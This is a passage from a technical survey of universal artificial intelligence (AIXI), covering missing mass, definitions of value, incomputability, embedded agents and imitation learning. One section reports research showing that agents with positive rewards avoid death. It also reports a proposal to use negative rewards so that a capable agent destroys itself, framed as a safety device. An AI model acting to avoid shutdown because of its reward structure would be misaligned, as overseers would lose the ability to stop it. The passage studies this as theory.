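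Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give such an algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It works for MDPs with infinitely many states, under standard assumptions from online learning, when the agent can ask a mentor and transfer knowledge between similar states. They suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent with a single life can earn high reward in an unknown, dangerous environment of unlimited size while needing less and less help.

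This work allows infinitely many states, which brings it closer to AIXI's setting, where the state is the whole history and never occurs twice. An agent that can't revisit a state can still learn from similar ones. But in the class of all computable environments, no measure of similarity is reliable, because for any history, some environment in the class behaves differently after it than after similar histories.

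## The chronological condition re-examined (2015–2026)

AIXI's candidate environments include some that can stop producing percepts altogether, unlike a trap, where the agent still receives percepts but its rewards are poor. The probability that an environment stops is called missing mass. Hutter accepted missing mass in 2000 because no program can list only the environments that never stop. Later papers showed that the agent's choices can depend on how we interpret missing mass. Others questioned whether an agent should treat its own actions purely as inputs, as AIXI does.

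### Two definitions of value

The recursive definition of value counts every reward the agent expects to receive, even if the environment stops afterwards. The iterative definition, which Hutter's 2005 book uses for agents with an infinite horizon, counts only rewards in histories that never end. After a history h before cycle t, the two values of a policy are

recursive: (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} Σ_{k=t}^{m} Σ_{e_t:k} γ_k r_k · ν(e_t:k | h a_t:k)

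iterative: (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_t:m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_t:m | h a_t:m)

The iterative formula, like Hutter's expectimax formula of 2000, counts a reward only if the percepts continue until cycle m, but here m goes to infinity.

Suppose a job gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, with a one-in-a-million chance per cycle that the environment stops. With γ = 0.95, its recursive value is 0.99998. Its iterative value is 0, because the environment eventually stops with probability one. An agent that uses iterative values would prefer a reward of 0.001 per cycle in an environment that never stops. Leike and Hutter prove that such an agent can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward available to it. The two definitions agree if the environment never stops.

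### How incomputable AIXI is

The choice of definition also affects how far AIXI is from being computable. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program eventually stops. A program with such an oracle can compute exactly what an ordinary program can settle on in the limit by revising its answers. A second oracle could answer the same question about programs that use the first, and a third about programs that use the second. Leike and Hutter prove that the following number of levels is enough:

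| agent | exactly optimal | within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| knows its environment, which never stops | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with recursive values | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with iterative values and a fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with iterative values and an infinite horizon | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality requires one more level because of ties. A program that approximates the values of two actions ever more closely can eventually determine which is greater if they differ, but it can never confirm that they are equal. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε can stop as soon as its approximations are close enough. The tolerance can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

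An infinite horizon adds another level only under the iterative definition. In the recursive formula, each further cycle adds a nonnegative amount, so the sum never decreases as m grows. In the iterative formula, a further cycle may add a reward but may also lower the probability of all the earlier rewards, so the sum can fall.

For example, let action α give a reward of ½ in every cycle. After action β, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but before the nth percept it searches for the nth pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). If there are only finitely many pairs, the environment eventually stops. With γ = 0.95, the recursive value of β exceeds ½ if the environment lasts at least 14 cycles, and a short search finds the fourteenth pair, 191 and 193. The iterative value of β is 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 otherwise, and no finite search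 can show that there are infinitely many.

Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment in which the agent must answer a question of this form after each of infinitely many histories, and a universal machine that gives this environment most of the weight. No program can settle on the right answer to all these questions, even if it can keep revising its answers. For this machine, near-optimal AIXI with iterative values is therefore not limit computable.

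AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. The proof resembles Lattimore and Hutter's proof about weak optimality, in that it uses an environment μ that runs the agent's program and gives no reward for the action that program outputs. In this version, a single deviation earns a reward of 1 forever. If AIXI were computable, its estimate of its own value in μ would approach 0, although deviating would always be worth at least w(μ). AIXI would then not be Bayes-optimal, which contradicts its definition.

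Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, because an ordinary program can then at least approximate the ideal. AIXI meets this requirement if its values are defined recursively and it is allowed to fall slightly short of the optimal value.

### Missing mass as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret missing mass as the probability that the agent dies. The agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again. They prove that nothing changes for an agent with recursive values if the missing mass leads instead to a "death state" with a reward of 0 forever.

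The agent therefore values death at 0, although nobody has specified this. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. In the following example with γ = 0.95, the agent can work safely for a reward of 0.5 per cycle, take a dangerous job that gives 0.9 but has a 10% chance of ending the interaction before each reward, or end the interaction at once:

| policy | value with these rewards | value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
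|---|---|---|
| safe work | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| dangerous work | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| immediate death | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the order of the three policies. In an environment that never stops, the subtraction would lower every policy's value by 1 and change no decision. Here, only the cycles in which the agent receives a percept count, so safe work loses 1, dangerous work loses 0.31 and immediate death loses nothing.

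Martin and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases, both for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since an agent would destroy itself once it was capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

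An agent that does not know its environment can't learn from its own death. Suppose the true environment μ has a 10% chance of stopping in every cycle, and let μ_norm be the same environment with its probabilities rescaled so that it never stops. Each percept the agent receives is 0.9 times as probable under μ as under μ_norm. Each cycle the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 0.9, making the agent more confident that the environment never stops. After 44 cycles, the odds are less than a hundredth of what they were.

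Martin and colleagues also prove that, if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero with probability one as its history grows without end. The result doesn't apply to a constant risk of 10%, because the agent then almost certainly dies at some point, which ends its history. It also covers only the actions that AIXI takes. If one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, an agent with positive rewards never jumps, so it may always believe that the jump would kill it.

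### Missing mass as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that missing mass tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program in the mixture may fail to print another percept because it is a defective predictor, even though the environment continues. They therefore propose interpreting missing mass as total ignorance about what comes next.

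On this reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. If the semimeasure assigns 0.5 to percept 0 and 0.3 to percept 1, the measures in the set assign between 0.5 and 0.7 to percept 0 and the rest to percept 1. Wyeth and Hutter compute values with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. If percept 0 carries a reward of 1 and percept 1 carries none, the value for this one cycle is 0.5.

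If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst possible continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The worst-case value then equals the recursive value, so death and ignorance lead to the same decisions. They can lead to different ones if the lowest reward is above 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction first. The discount weights are 2^−t, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If missing mass means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

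Σ_t 2^−t · 2^−t · 2 = ⅔

If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, for every cycle after the percepts stop. The value of always choosing action 2 then rises to 4/3, making action 2 the better choice.

Under the ignorance reading, shifting the rewards also no longer changes the agent's preference. If the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the worst continuation gives −1 per cycle, so all values fall by 1 and the agent still prefers safe work.

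Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, which need not contain rewards. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which means that events in the distant future make little difference. Without continuity there may be no best policy, as with the prize that grows for as long as the agent waits. If a program can approximate both the utility function and the environment from below, it can also approximate the best worst-case value from below. This can fail under the death reading if rewards are negative.

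Worst-case values can't express every preference about death. An agent might prefer an early death to every possible continuation. The death reading allows this by giving a high utility to some finite histories, but a worst-case agent values missing mass at most as highly as the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead, as Solomonoff did.

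### Actions as evidence or as interventions

One could extend Solomonoff's predictor more directly than AIXI's mixture does by treating the whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … as one string and predicting every symbol in it. Each candidate λ would then describe a complete world, including the agent and how likely it is to take each action.

Such an agent can update its beliefs in two ways when it acts. It can condition on the action as evidence, which multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability λ(a | h) that the candidate gave the action. Or it can treat the action as an intervention, set from outside, and leave the weights unchanged. In both cases, it treats the percept that follows as evidence.

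The difference can change a decision about the two buttons. The right button gives a reward with probability 0.7. In λ_1, the left button does so with probability 0.8 and the agent presses left 90% of the time. In λ_2, the left button gives a reward with probability 0.4 and the agent presses left 10% of the time. Both candidates start with weight ½, and the agent looks one cycle ahead. If pressing left is an intervention, the weights stay at ½, the left button has an expected reward of 0.6, and the agent presses right. If pressing left is evidence, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected reward is

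0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

so the agent presses left.

Suppose the left button in fact gives a reward with probability 0.4. The rewards then typically multiply the odds in favour of λ_1 by about 0.68 per press, but the press itself multiplies them by 9. The odds therefore grow about sixfold per press, and the agent becomes more and more certain of a false hypothesis despite continuing to receive evidence against it.

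This happens because neither candidate describes the actual situation, in which the left button is poor and the agent always presses it. A third candidate that did would eventually gain the most weight, however small its initial weight, because it would predict both the actions and the rewards better than λ_1. An agent that learns from its own actions therefore needs a class of candidates that includes its own behaviour, which is the grain-of-truth condition that AIQI also needs.

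An action is evidence about the environment only if the prior links the two. If we gave weight ¼ to each combination of the two machines and the two pressing habits, a press would be evidence about the habit but not about the machine. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that if a joint mixture gives independent weights to policies and environments, conditioning on actions gives AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor.

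### From joint distributions to environments

We can turn any ordinary semimeasure over histories into an environment by multiplying its conditional probabilities for the percepts and leaving out those for the actions. The result is a chronological semimeasure, provided that the conditional probabilities are defined. Conversely, any chronological semimeasure becomes an ordinary semimeasure over histories if we choose each action uniformly at random. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a function is a chronological semimeasure exactly when it can be built from an ordinary semimeasure by multiplying percept probabilities as above.

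The correspondence seems to fail for functions that a program can approximate from below. Adding random actions causes no difficulty, because it only divides each probability by a known number. But extracting an environment requires ratios, and a ratio can fall when its denominator rises. Suppose a program has so far found a probability of 0.2 for a history that ends in a certain percept and 0.25 for the same history without that percept, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If the second probability later rises to 0.5 and the first stays the same, the ratio drops to 0.4, so 0.8 was not a lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the correspondence appears to fail, because they have no clean example in which the whole product of ratios can't be approximated from below by some other method.

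They then define joint AIXI, an agent that plans with the environment model extracted from Solomonoff's universal distribution over histories. The agent's actions change the weights, so this model is not a fixed weighted sum of candidate environments. Proofs that rely on the linearity of value, such as the proof of Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, therefore don't apply directly.

Joint AIXI's model can fail in a very simple environment where each percept copies the previous action. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about binary sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some such sequences, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the repeated bit does not converge to 1. If it keeps returning to 0.9, for example, the product of these probabilities goes to zero. So for some sequence of actions, the total probability that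 joint AIXI's model assigns to the true percepts goes to zero. AIXI's mixture dominates the copying environment, so the probability it assigns to the true percepts stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions.

Missing mass contributes to this failure. If we rescale the universal distribution so that its predictions sum to 1, the extracted model does learn to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments but leave the question open.

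The negative results assume that an adversary picks the actions, because joint AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be in the class of candidates. No computable sequence of actions causes the failure, and joint AIXI may never produce a sequence that does, so we don't know whether the agent behaves badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter see these difficulties as justifying Hutter's decision in 2000 to build a separate universal mixture for environments.

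### Embedded agents and their copies

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* recommends reflective oracles as a solution because they let an agent belong to its own class of candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this idea. Its agents have a mixture ρ over complete worlds, called universes, and treat their own actions as evidence. To plan, an agent keeps ρ's predictions of percepts after each action but replaces ρ's predictions of its own actions with the policy it is evaluating.

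The main gain is that agents can account for their similarity to others. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives 0. An agent that treats its action as an intervention assigns a fixed probability p to the other copy cooperating. It expects 0.2 + 0.8p from defecting and 0.6p from cooperating, so it defects. If the agent treats its action as evidence and is certain that its copy will do the same, it expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

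A simplicity prior creates this link between the agents without anyone adding it by hand. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent needs only one description of that agent, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that length needs two, so the prior gives the universe with the copies far more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy at least somewhat informative about its environment. It also argues that the evidential rule suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and have no simple way to represent an intervention.

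The convergence results require the mixture to contain the actual universe, which includes the agent. The paper meets this requirement with either a reflective oracle or a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that programs in its own class can consult. The paper introduces this kind of predictor and proves that one exists. The mixture must also give every action a positive probability after every history, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on some of the actions it is considering.

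Under these conditions, agents come to predict each other correctly on the histories they produce and converge, within a small tolerance, to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of other agents. As with AIXI, these beliefs can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may go on believing that its copy would defect even if the agent itself cooperated.

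### Imitation without learning from one's own actions

Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) also starts from a mixture over complete histories but treats the agent's actions as interventions. His example is two programs that predict the same responses from the world but different actions by the agent. If the agent's actions counted as evidence, it would come to favour whichever program predicted its choices, although it had learned nothing about the world.

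Wyeth and Hutter had briefly considered a mixture with the same update rule. They showed that it dominates both AIXI's mixture and the model that joint AIXI uses. Ortega's class of candidates is smaller because he requires that a program can approximate the probability of each next symbol from below, not only that of the whole history. This avoids the problem with ratios but excludes some candidates in Solomonoff's class.

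Ortega's agent samples each action from its current mixture's predictions instead of maximising reward, and so continues the patterns it has observed. In his model, the world sometimes supplies an action itself, as a demonstration, and sometimes leaves the action to the agent. A random device determines which, and the agent must not be able to tell in advance. If it could, two candidates might predict the same actions in all the demonstrations but different actions on the agent's own turns.

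The guarantee compares the agent's action probabilities with those of the action the world would have written in the same slot. Let D_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two at the agent's tth turn. If the odds that a slot goes to the agent never exceed r to 1, then

Σ_t E[D_t] ≤ r · (−ln w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the program that generates the world's symbols. For a weight of 2^−20 and slots that go to either side with equal probability, the total divergence is at most about 13.9 over the agent's infinite life. If the world's choice is always certain, the expected number of times the agent deviates from it is also at most 13.9. If the agent fills nine slots out of ten, the limit rises to about 125.

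This bound grows only in proportion to the length of the program, as in passive prediction, because the world keeps demonstrating the right action. The agent at the lock with a 20-bit code had no such demonstrations and could need about a million attempts. But the demonstrations must continue forever. With r = 9, the world has to fill at least one slot in ten on average. Mentee, by contrast, asks its mentor less and less often. Ortega's bound also does not guarantee that the demonstrated behaviour is good. If the world always demonstrates "up" where "down" would give twice the reward, the agent learns to play "up".
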